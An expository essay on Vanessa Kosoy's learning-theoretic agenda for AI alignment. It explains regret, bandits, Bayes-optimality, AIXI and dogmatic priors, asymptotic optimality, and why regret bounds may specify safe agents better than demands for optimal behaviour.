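# Specifying Safe AI Agents by Regret Bounds Instead of Optimal Behaviour

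## Agents, environments and regret

Regret is how much less utility an agent can expect than if it had known its environment from the start and acted optimally. Learning theorists use it to evaluate algorithms for problems such as choosing between treatments in a trial or advertisements on a page. Vanessa Kosoy uses it to specify safe AI agents. Her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, looks for agents whose regret provably stays under some bound in every environment of a broad class. A more familiar kind of specification requires the agent to act optimally. The two kinds of specification permit different behaviour, especially while the agent is still learning.

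### The setting

An agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a chess program or a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. The environment is everything that responds to those choices. For the robot, this includes the corridors, the lifts, its own battery and the people who get in its way. In each round, the agent picks an action from a fixed list and the environment returns an observation. The observation may depend on the whole history of actions and observations, not only on the latest action.

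A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, based on what it has seen so far. "Take the lift unless it has failed twice today" is a policy. A complete learning algorithm is also a policy, because it turns a history of actions and observations into a next action. The theory therefore doesn't need a separate object for "the agent after training". One policy covers both the agent's early mistakes and its later competence, and the policy's utility includes what the agent earns in both periods.

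We judge the agent by the utility function, which is usually a sum of rewards over time, such as one point for each parcel that arrives. The reward can be a signal sent to the agent, or a formula that nobody sends and that the agent may have to learn.

When the agent runs indefinitely, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, so two policies may both score infinity. A discount factor γ below 1 prevents this by giving later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a parcel delivered 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one delivered today. The agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that count, is 1/(1−γ), which here is 100. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon to 1,000 steps.

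Most of the theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), environments in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The delivery robot's environment is an MDP if nothing beyond the robot's position, battery level and chosen action affects these probabilities. For example, if the robot is on the third floor with a half-charged battery and chooses to go to the lift, it might reach the lift with probability 95% and get stuck behind a trolley with probability 5%, whatever happened earlier in the day. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a finite MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a table of transition probabilities, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state.

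### Regret

If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the utility in Kosoy's paper is

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ in front makes the weights add up to 1. An agent that receives the top reward at every step gets a utility of exactly 1, one that never receives anything gets 0, and the utility reads as a weighted average reward per step. Write EU^π(γ) for the expected utility of a policy π in a given environment, and EU*(γ) for the highest expected utility that any policy achieves there. The regret of π in that environment is

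Reg(γ) = EU*(γ) − EU^π(γ)

EU*(γ) is the expected utility of the best policy for the true environment. This policy is the comparator, the standard against which the agent's loss is measured. The standard is demanding because the comparator is suited to the true environment from the start, while the agent has to learn about that environment from experience. However, the comparator is chosen without knowledge of how chance events will turn out. In a casino, this would mean knowing the odds of every machine but not whether the next pull wins. Regret defined this way is never negative because no policy has higher expected utility than the best one.

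Because rewards and weights are scaled as above, this regret lies between 0 and 1. It is normalised regret, a loss per step. Much of the literature instead uses cumulative regret, which sums the losses over the whole run, often over a fixed number of steps without discounting. In the discounted setting, cumulative regret equals normalised regret divided by 1 − γ, which is the same as multiplying it by the horizon.

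Cumulative regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the horizon. Suppose it grows like the horizon to the power 3/4, the rate Kosoy proves for the agent in her paper. Leaving constants aside, a horizon of 10,000 steps then allows a total loss of 1,000, or 0.1 a step, and a horizon of 100 million steps allows a total loss of one million, or 0.01 a step. As the horizon keeps growing, the average loss goes to zero. With linear regret, the average settles at some positive level instead, so the agent keeps incurring losses from its ignorance however long it has had to learn. A sublinear bound thus gives a precise meaning to "the agent learns its environment", while still allowing the total loss to grow without limit.

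### Two slot machines

The simplest learning problems have no states. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, each with its own fixed odds, and has to find the good ones by playing. Learning theorists call this a multi-armed bandit.

An agent plays two machines a total of 100,000 times. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the agent does not know which is which. Rewards are not discounted. The comparator always plays the better machine, so its expected total reward is 60,000. The agent's policy is to try each machine 1,000 times and then stay with whichever paid more often.

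The trial's thousand pulls on the worse machine lose 0.1 each on average, or 100 in total. The worse machine might also look better after the trial. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities strays far from its expected value, bounds the chance of this. The expected difference between the two observed averages is 0.1, and the probability that the observed difference is zero or below is at most exp(−1,000 × 0.1²/2) = exp(−5), about 0.7%. A wrong choice would lose 0.1 on each of the remaining 98,000 pulls, or 9,800, so this risk adds at most about 66 to the expected loss. The total regret is at most about 166, or 0.0017 a step.

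Nearly all of the certain loss falls in the first 2,000 plays, when the agent spends half its time on the worse machine. This isn't visible in the average over the whole run. The figure of 66 is pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of the data. Under a normal approximation, the chance of a wrong choice is only a few in a million. Learning theorists accept the looser bound because the inequality holds without any approximation.

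If the trial is fixed at 1,000 pulls per machine, the policy's cumulative regret grows linearly with the horizon. The chance of committing to the wrong machine stays the same however long the agent plays, so the expected loss per step from that mistake is small but constant. Letting the trial grow with the horizon fixes this. If the agent will play T times and tries each machine 200 × ln T times, the chance of a wrong choice is at most 1/T, and the total regret is at most about 20 × ln T. For a million plays, the agent pulls each machine some 2,760 times in the trial, and its regret is at most about 276, or 0.0003 per step. For a billion plays, the regret is at most about 415.

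The number 200 comes from the gap of 0.1 between the machines, which a designer may not know. A trial whose length grows like the square root of T also gives sublinear regret, whatever the gap. The designer needs to know less in advance, but the agent plays the worse machine for longer.

### Learning a class of environments

If the designer had known that the left-hand machine was better, the rule "always play the left" would have had no regret. A learning problem arises only when one policy has to cope with several environments and nobody can say beforehand which of them it will meet. The hypothesis class is the set of environments for which a guarantee is claimed. For the gambler, it might contain just two environments, "left pays 0.6 and right 0.5" and the reverse, or it might contain every possible pair of odds.

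A prior gives each member of the class a weight for how plausible it is before any observation. A gambler with no reason to favour either of the two hypotheses would give each a weight of one half. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected utility averaged over the class using these weights. Regret, as defined above, refers to one environment at a time and needs no prior.

Under Kosoy's definition, a hypothesis class is learnable when there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose normalised regret goes to zero in every member of the class as γ approaches 1. The family has to be chosen before knowing which member is the actual environment. Both of the gambler's classes are learnable, but some others are not, especially those in which an early mistake can be irreversible.

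This definition does not require an agent to learn equally fast in every environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier essay by Kosoy, proves that a class of environments that can be listed one after another is learnable if every finite part of it is. For a modest horizon, the agent uses a policy that handles only the first few environments on the list. It adds another only when the horizon is long enough for the regret on all of them together to be small. Every environment is eventually included, but one far down the list may have no useful guarantee until the horizon is astronomically long. Finding out how long an agent needs therefore requires a regret bound with an explicit rate, which learnability alone does not provide.

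The other feature is that the limit is taken over the discount factor, and each discount factor may have its own policy. Kosoy notes in the same essay that a single environment is always learnable on her definition, even if no fixed policy brings the regret to zero. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either keep training, which earns nothing, or retire. If it retires after n steps of training, it earns 1 − 1/(n+1) at every step from then on. The agent knows all this. If its policy is to retire after 9 steps, it then earns 0.9 a step, so its regret is about 0.1 for long horizons. A later fixed date reduces this regret but doesn't eliminate it, and an agent that never retires earns nothing. The regret does go to zero if the policy can change with the horizon, for instance by training for about the square root of the horizon. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, the agent trains for 100 and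 gets a utility of about 0.98, and this figure approaches 1 as the horizon lengthens.

There was nothing to learn in that environment, so it should not count as unlearnable. Letting the policy depend on γ fixes this problem. It also suits the gambler, whose trial period should depend on how long he plans to stay.

Taking the limit in γ also makes the early steps count. A criterion that fixed a policy and required only that its behaviour become optimal as time goes on would let an agent waste its first billion steps, since no finite stretch affects a limit in time. Discounting gives those steps a definite weight, so the horizon determines how long a learning period is tolerable. With γ = 0.999, the first thousand steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and an agent that wastes them has failed. With γ = 0.999999, they carry 0.1%, and the agent can use them to explore.

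The drawback is that somebody must choose the horizon before the agent starts. An algorithm is called "anytime" if it needs no such choice and its guarantee holds whenever it is stopped. Kosoy states that her 2019 algorithm is not anytime, because its parameters have to be tuned to the discount factor. Its user cannot later judge it over a longer run and expect the same guarantee to hold.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

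Kosoy is an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, according to Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (2023). She published the first full statement of her agenda in July 2018. Under this agenda, researchers first define the properties a good agent should have, then ask whether any agent could have them and how much data it would need. They next consider how much computation it would need, and finally design a practical algorithm. The early models may be crude, provided that they capture part of the real problem and can be refined.

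The agenda mainly seeks to prove regret bounds, because a regret bound guarantees performance as measured by a utility function. To the extent that the utility function reflects what people want, the bound guarantees that the agent serves them. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Kosoy answered in 2018 that the argument still has content, because one can set up the learning problem so that the agent has no direct access to the true reward and must learn about it from a human.

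Kosoy restated the agenda five years later in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), partly because most of the writing it had produced was technical and left readers unsure what the mathematics was for. The agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents in which one could prove that a given design is aligned, or at least state a well-supported conjecture that it is. A proof would reduce the question to whether its assumptions hold. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is his birthday. She thinks experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know how far their results apply to new scales and new kinds of system.

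The restatement also defines learning in terms of regret. On Kosoy's account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Learning which hypothesis is true therefore means converging on optimal behaviour for that hypothesis, and a theorem about regret in each environment gives both what an agent can learn and how much experience it needs. The amount of experience matters for any plan to have an AI learn human values, because the plan is of little use if the learning takes too long.

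In 2023 Kosoy said she was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so in time, with most of the work still to be done. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* for newcomers puts textbooks on bandits and Markov decision processes before the agenda's own papers, and links from that page show that she was still recruiting researchers to mentor in January 2026. She describes the programme as starting from AIXI, a model of ideal agency that Marcus Hutter defined by requiring optimal behaviour.

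## What a demand for optimal behaviour specifies

"Optimal" can mean at least three things when an agent doesn't know its environment. The agent might have to take the best action in its true environment from the first step, the best action given its beliefs, or the best action after enough experience. No learner can do the first. Agents that do the second or third are possible, at least in theory, but they may still behave in ways a designer would want to rule out.

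### Optimal from the first step

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, A or B, at every step. Either A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, or the reverse. The agent doesn't know which, and it can switch buttons at any time.

Whichever button the agent presses first, it errs in the environment where the other button gives the reward. An agent that randomises, pressing A first with probability p, errs with probability 1 − p where A gives the reward and p where B does, so in at least one environment it errs with probability one half or more. No agent can therefore meet a specification that demands optimal behaviour from the first step in both environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, raise the same objection to this notion of optimality, because the policy has to know the true environment in advance.

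Yet the task is about as easy as a learning problem can be. Consider the rule "press A once, keep pressing it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switch to B for good". Its total regret is 0 if A is the rewarded button and 1 if B is, however long the agent runs. With γ = 0.99, the normalised regret is at most 0.01. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first button, then always presses the one it has learned is rewarded, has an expected total regret of one half in each environment, and no policy can guarantee less than that in both. Under a demand for zero regret, both of these sensible rules fail, just as a policy that alternates between the buttons forever and misses half the available reward does.

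### Bayes-optimality and AIXI

An agent can satisfy a demand for Bayes-optimality, because with finitely many actions and observations and a discount factor below 1, some policy attains the highest expected utility averaged over the prior. If the agent gives each of the two button environments a weight of one half, either first press is Bayes-optimal. If it gives a weight of 0.7 to the environment in which pressing A is rewarded, it must press A first to be Bayes-optimal.

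AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a very broad prior. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, including environments with chance events. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long has weight 2^−K, which is about 1/1,000 for 10 bits and about one millionth for 20 bits. AIXI follows the policy π that maximises the sum of w(ν) × V^π(ν) over all the environments, where w(ν) is the weight of environment ν and V^π(ν) is the expected discounted utility of π in ν. No computer program can carry out this calculation exactly, which is one reason Kosoy treats AIXI as a toy model.

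A Bayes-optimal agent plans around what it might learn and how it could use the information, rather than just taking whichever action looks best at the moment. Suppose button A yields 0.5 at every step, and the agent believes that B yields 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. A single press of B reveals which. If the agent can return to A, trying B and then keeping the better button has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5γ, or 0.48 + 0.1γ. This exceeds 0.5 for any γ above 0.2, so an agent that looks even two steps ahead will try B.

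Now suppose the first press of B is final. With probability 0.8 the agent gets 0.6 at every step from then on, and with probability 0.2 it gets 0 at every step, whatever it does. B is now worth 0.48 a step on average and A is worth 0.5, so the agent presses A. Pressing A teaches it nothing about B, so it faces the same choice with the same beliefs at every step and never tries B. If B would have given 0.6, the agent loses 0.1 at every step. Its normalised regret is then 0.1 at every discount factor, so a longer horizon does not reduce it.

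Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia". In her example, an agent that thinks lifting its left arm might send it to hell never lifts the arm, so it never learns otherwise.

"Paranoia" is a fair name only if the belief is unfounded. If the designer has good evidence for a one-in-five chance of permanent ruin, most people would want the agent to leave B alone. But the agent behaves the same way if the 0.2 came from a careless choice of prior, and no later experience will correct it. The behaviour is also sensitive to small changes in the belief. An agent that believes B is good with probability 0.84 instead of 0.8 is also Bayes-optimal, but it values B at 0.504 and presses it at the first opportunity, despite estimating a 16% chance of ruin.

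### Universal priors that go wrong

In pure prediction, a preference for simplicity like AIXI's does help keep such beliefs in check. There, a Bayesian learner with the same kind of prior guesses the next symbol of a sequence. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which the theory represents by a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). If some program generates the sequence, changing the language changes the bound on the learner's errors only by a constant. The learner sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so its errors are revealed.

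But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable protection. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that can keep AIXI following almost any computable policy, such as "stay at the charging station" for a delivery robot.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior and the mixture of environments ξ that it defines. Leike and Hutter then describe an environment ν that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior assigns weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, for some small number ε. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight because ξ contains them all, so the dogmatic prior is still universal.

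While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation changes their weights, which stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). A deviation yields no reward under ν and at most 1 a step under ξ, so the agent values it at no more than ε/(1+ε), or about 0.0099 when ε = 0.01. The robot therefore stays at the charging station as long as it expects more than 0.01 a step there.

Leike and Hutter also apply this to a prediction game with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent with a horizon of one step would be immune, because punishment at later steps doesn't affect its choices.

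A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent whose objective covers only its first m steps. In the programming language behind this prior, every program begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions, and all scramblings carry equal weight. Each action therefore has the same expected consequences, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", under which AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, takes no action.

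These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the languages behind them should count as unnatural. Defining "natural" is harder. One proposal is to require that each language and a reference language can simulate each other with few extra bits. Simulating the ordinary language on the dogmatic one takes only about 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic language on the ordinary one takes more bits as the program for the chosen policy gets longer, and that program is short if the policy is to do nothing. The requirement would therefore exclude elaborate dogmas more readily than simple ones, and somebody would still have to choose the reference language.

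The same problem affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They score a policy by its average utility over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it plans with the prior used for scoring, but with a dogmatic prior it can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Scoring with a suitably chosen universal prior also gives a nearly perfect score to a policy that does nothing.

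These results show that calling an agent Bayes-optimal means little without naming the prior, though they do not prove that a sensible prior leads to foolish behaviour. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the Bayes-optimal one under some universal prior, at least on the histories that the policy itself can produce. A designer could even use a dogmatic prior to hold an agent to a safe policy, but she would already need to have that policy, and requiring optimality would add very little to it.

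Pareto optimality does not require choosing a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. In the two-button problem, this excludes some bad policies, such as alternating forever, because "try A, then keep pressing whichever button gives reward" is better in both environments. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

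The proof shows that for any policy and any supposedly better one, there is an environment in which the first does better. Suppose one robot drives into a wall and a supposedly better robot doesn't. The two act alike until one hits the wall and the other turns. Some computable environment reproduces everything up to that moment, then gives a reward of 1 for ever to the robot that hits the wall and 0 for ever to the other. The careful robot does worse in that environment, so it isn't better across the whole class of environments. The environment needs only a finite number of states, some of them hidden from the agent, so a designer cannot avoid the result merely by excluding very complicated environments.

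### Optimal in the long run

A designer can avoid relying on a prior by asking that the agent eventually behave optimally in every environment of the class. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak version of this demand. Both use the gap, at each step, between the discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on and the most any policy could obtain from the same point. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to go to zero in every environment. The weak version requires only that the average gap over all steps so far go to zero.

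An agent can therefore make infinitely many serious mistakes and still be weakly asymptotically optimal, provided that the mistakes become rare enough. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy for two slot machines, one paying 1 and the other 0, that plays the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 19 mistakes in the first half a million steps, so its regret is tiny. But the gap is at least 1 − γ at each mistake, however late, so the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

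Both versions are limits in time, so they ignore what the agent does over any finite period. In the two-button problem, an agent could alternate between the buttons for a billion steps, losing half a billion in reward, and still satisfy the strong version by pressing only the rewarding button from then on.

The comparison is an even weaker test when a mistake is permanent. If the agent enters a state where the reward is 0 forever, no policy can do any better from there, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and think it is unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with inescapable states. Regret includes the loss from the mistake because it compares the agent with the best policy followed from the first step. If that policy would have received a reward of 1 per step, an agent that ruins itself immediately has a normalised regret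 close to 1.

The demand does not restrict behaviour over any finite period, but it is still hard to satisfy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting rule. In one environment, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the discounted weight, so an agent falls about 1/8 short of the optimal value each time it begins a run of 29 "down" presses. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some step T. A second environment is identical until T, after which 29 consecutive presses of "down" unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes those presses, so it never discovers the reward and gets at most 1/2 a step when a discounted average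 of roughly 3/4 is available.

Weak asymptotic optimality is attainable with a constant discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's policy keeps a list of environments and usually acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions, and these bursts slowly get longer. No deterministic computable policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, because the class contains an environment that runs the agent's own program and gives a reward of 1 for any action the agent doesn't choose. With some far-sighted discounting rules, no policy succeeds. If the agent always looks about as far ahead as it has already been running, its bursts of exploration take up too much of its time.

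AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal for computable environments in general. Hutter had conjectured that it was, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it eventually stops exploring in some of these environments.

Later work found agents that succeed by randomising. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for about one horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap goes to zero whenever the agent's class of environments is countable and contains the true one. They also show that Thompson sampling fails the strong version, and leave open whether any randomised policy satisfies it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives an agent that satisfies it for bounded horizons by making exploratory "expeditions" with a probability that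 falls to zero.

A designer can't use these theorems to work out how long the agent will take to approach optimal behaviour. Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence and think one is probably impossible for classes this broad. For smaller classes of deterministic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) limits the number of steps at which the agent falls short of the optimum by more than a given amount. This begins to resemble a regret bound, because it restricts the agent's behaviour before it has finished learning.

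Asymptotic optimality can also make an agent more dangerous during that time. Leike and colleagues note that such an agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain "hidden treasure". A later theorem shows that, where lasting damage is possible, this much exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates the agent. BayesExp, an algorithm that adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

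### The case for Bayes-optimality

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up to get it. Leike and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a row of slot machines. The first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The agent doesn't know which one pays 1. Suppose there are 1,000 other machines and the first pays 0.9995. Over 1,000 plays, an agent that stays with the first machine loses only 0.5. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others on average before finding the best, so it loses about 500. It would then need another million plays to earn this back.

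The designer knew from the start that the search was hardly worth making, and the Bayes-optimal agent uses that knowledge. By definition, no other policy does better on average under the prior. If the prior includes everything the designer knows about the environment, including which actions might be catastrophic, the agent uses all of it from its first action. A criterion that concerns only the distant future makes no use of this knowledge.

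Bayes-optimality also doesn't require the class of environments to be learnable. Suppose one of two buttons permanently ruins everything, the other permanently secures the best outcome, and the only way to find out which is which is to press one. No policy has low regret in both cases. A Bayes-optimal agent with even slight evidence in favour of one button will still press that button, and it is hard to think of a better choice. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, argued to Kosoy for agents of this kind, with a fixed prior and no guarantee across a broad class of environments.

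### Planning when mistakes are permanent

Permanent mistakes also make the Bayes-optimal policy hard to compute. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy notes that feasible algorithms can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour for some priors, such as priors over MDPs with few states, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other. If some moves can't be undone, even coming close to the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, and it stays so when the agent has a fairly small set of hypotheses and none of them involves chance. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found one.

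To see where the difficulty comes from, imagine an agent that has to set 30 switches in order, each up or down. It has 100 equally likely hypotheses, each specifying positions for three of the switches. Under each hypothesis, the agent earns 1 at every step after it first sets one of those three switches to its specified position. If it sets all 30 without doing so, it earns 0 forever.

Planning for any one of these hypotheses is easy, because the agent only has to set one switch correctly. But the Bayes-optimal agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so when the horizon is long, it has to find the combination of settings that succeeds under as many of the hundred as possible. This is maximum satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. There are about a billion combinations for 30 switches and more than 10^90 for 300.

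Setting the switches at random succeeds, on average, under seven eighths of the hypotheses. Guaranteeing noticeably more is NP-hard in general, even when some combination of settings would succeed under every hypothesis. So unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, any fast planner will in some cases run a nearly one-in-eight risk of permanent failure when a perfect planner would run none.

If failure only returned the agent to the first switch, the agent could set every switch up on its first pass and every switch down on its second. One of these passes must succeed, because each hypothesis names at least one up or down position. The agent would reach the reward within 60 steps without solving the planning problem, and its regret per step would be negligible over a long run.

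NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Kosoy's agenda includes searching for approximation algorithms with the best feasible guarantees. She leaves open whether Bayesian planning is harder than the usual NP-hard problems, which would make good approximations less likely.

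## What a regret bound specifies instead

A regret bound allows an agent to fall short of the best possible behaviour, but only by a stated amount, and it covers every environment in a stated class. To specify an agent this way, a designer picks a hypothesis class H and a function f, and requires that

for every environment μ in H and every discount factor γ, Reg_μ(γ) ≤ f(1/(1−γ), C(H))

Here Reg_μ(γ) is the agent's normalised regret in μ, 1/(1−γ) is its horizon, and C(H) is a measure of the class's complexity, such as the number of environments in it. As in the definition of learnability, the agent's policy may depend on γ but not on μ.

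### Four choices

The gambler who tries each of two slot machines 200 × ln T times and then stays with the better one meets a requirement of this kind. His total regret over T plays is at most about 20 × ln T for every pair of machines whose average payouts differ by 0.1. Stating this bound requires choosing a class (pairs of machines with that gap), a comparator (always playing the better machine), a rate (20 × ln T) and a utility function (the total payout).

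Each choice affects what the bound guarantees. If the class includes pairs with any gap, however small, the best regret any policy can guarantee across the whole class grows at about the square root of T, not logarithmically. If the comparator is a human gambler with bad habits, the agent can meet the bound while playing badly. A rate of 0.1 × T would permit any behaviour, because even an agent that always plays the worse machine has only that much regret. If the utility function counts money lost instead of money won, the same theorem guarantees that the agent will find the worse machine.

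Designers would like a general formula for the rate. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers a natural candidate for environments without traps, which are mistakes that permanently lose value. The bound would combine fixed powers of the horizon, the length of the environment's shortest description, and the environment's diameter (the time an agent needs to travel between its two most distant states).

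A password game shows that no such bound is possible. The agent types a string of binary digits and can collect a reward only if the string matches a password. A wrong guess sends it back to the start. A 20-digit password takes 20 bits to describe, and an agent that knows it reaches the reward in about 20 steps. An agent that doesn't know it needs over 500,000 guesses on average, or about ten million steps. With 40 digits, the description length and the diameter double, but the number of guesses grows about a millionfold. As passwords get longer, the number of guesses outgrows any fixed power of the description length and the diameter. The designer has to exclude such environments from the class or accept a much weaker rate.

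### From performance to alignment

Kosoy argued in 2018 that a performance guarantee is to some extent an alignment guarantee if the reward is aligned.

Suppose the best policy for the delivery robot achieves the maximum utility of 1, and any run in which the robot injures somebody has a utility of at most 0.5. If the probability of an injury is p, the robot's expected utility is at most 1 − 0.5p, so its regret is at least 0.5p. A regret bound of 0.01 therefore limits the probability of an injury to at most 2%. The designer doesn't have to list the ways in which a robot can injure people, because every one of them lowers the utility.

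The guarantee is weaker when an injury reduces utility less. If an injury reduces utility by only 0.05, a regret of 0.01 is compatible with a 20% chance of one. Because of discounting, an injury late in the run reduces utility less than an early one, so the bound restricts it less. If injuries don't affect utility at all, the bound doesn't restrict them.

### What the looser demand gains

Many different policies can meet the same regret bound. In the two-button problem, pressing A first, pressing B first and tossing a coin all keep total regret to at most 1. A designer can also divide up the permitted regret. For example, if learning adds at most 0.006 in normalised regret and a fast but approximate planner adds at most 0.003, the agent still meets a bound of 0.01. Because the bound allows approximation, ordinary programs can meet it, whereas no program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly.

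The agent doesn't have to reason in Bayesian terms either. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state, has no prior over environments. Kosoy says it still satisfies a bound on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over a prior. She expects deep learning versions to satisfy one too, though nobody can yet identify the right prior or the rate. In her view, a reinforcement learning algorithm isn't reasonable unless its Bayesian regret vanishes in the limit for some natural prior.

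The bound holds in each environment separately, so an agent that behaves badly in one of them can violate it whatever its prior. A robot running AIXI with a dogmatic prior can sit at the charging station for ever and still be Bayes-optimal. But if H contains an ordinary office in which deliveries earn rewards, that robot violates any reasonable regret bound.

A bound with an explicit rate also shows how much experience the agent needs. Suppose an AI learns what people want by asking them questions, and its designers want an average regret of 0.01 per question. Ignoring constants, 10,000 questions are enough if total regret grows like the square root of the number of questions. A person answering one question a minute around the clock would finish in about a week. If total regret grows like the 3/4 power, the rate Kosoy proved in 2019, the AI needs 100 million questions, which would take that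 person about 190 years.

Regret also depends on how much the agent has to learn. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy showed that in bandit problems regret scales with the square root of the prior's entropy, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty in bits. The time needed to reach a given average regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of bits. An agent that starts with 65,536 equally likely hypotheses (16 bits) needs about four times as long as one that starts with 16 (4 bits).

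In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wants frequentist guarantees, which hold in each environment and not only on average. Kosoy's first reason is partly that we need to know how much experience learning takes.

Her second reason is that we observe only one universe. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but that alone doesn't explain why it should do well in ours, or why the algorithms that do well in ours should be Bayes-optimal.

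The third reason comes from evolution. Our ancestors survived by gathering berries and running away from lions, yet we write software and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some general property that makes them effective in environments very different from the ones that shaped them.

This last argument is the weakest of the three because the same facts fit other explanations. A commenter on the 2018 agenda suggested that intelligence is a large collection of innovations, each helping a little on a fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, but thought only a few of them would matter if one ignores modest differences in performance, such as logarithmic factors in a regret bound.

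### Bayesian regret and Bayes-optimality

Bayesian regret connects regret bounds to the Bayes-optimal agents of the previous section. Let environment i have prior weight w_i, and let V_i* and V_i^π be the expected utilities there of the best policy and of policy π. The Bayesian regret of π is

BR(π) = Σ w_i (V_i* − V_i^π) = Σ w_i V_i* − Σ w_i V_i^π

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is the expected utility of π under the prior, which a Bayes-optimal policy maximises, so minimising Bayesian regret is the same as maximising prior expected utility. If any policy achieves a Bayesian regret of 0.01 or less, the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

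A limit on Bayesian regret can still rule out a Bayes-optimal agent, because the best available policy may not be good. Suppose an agent can stay with button A for 0.5 a step or irrevocably press B, which gives 0.6 a step with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. An agent that knew the truth would earn 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58 a step on average. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with A and earns 0.5, so its Bayesian regret is 0.08, and no other policy has less. If the designer requires regret of at most 0.05, no agent qualifies, and she learns that the task is unsafe to hand over in its present form. If she had required only Bayes-optimality, she would have accepted the agent without any warning.

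A bound on average regret gives a weaker bound for each environment. Environment i contributes w_i times its regret to the average, and since regret is never negative, this contribution can't exceed the average. The regret in environment i is therefore at most BR(π)/w_i. With 10 equally likely hypotheses and a Bayesian regret of 0.01, the regret in each environment is at most 0.1, and it reaches 0.1 in one environment if it is zero in the other nine. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the agent could have the maximum regret of 1 in 10,000 of them and still have a Bayesian regret of 0.01.

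Under a universal prior, the Bayesian regret needed to guarantee a given regret in a particular environment halves with every extra bit in that environment's description. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 in an environment with a 20-bit description from a bound on Bayesian regret, the designer needs that bound to be about one in a hundred million. Conversely, a regret of at most 0.01 in every environment implies a Bayesian regret of at most 0.01 under every prior on the class.

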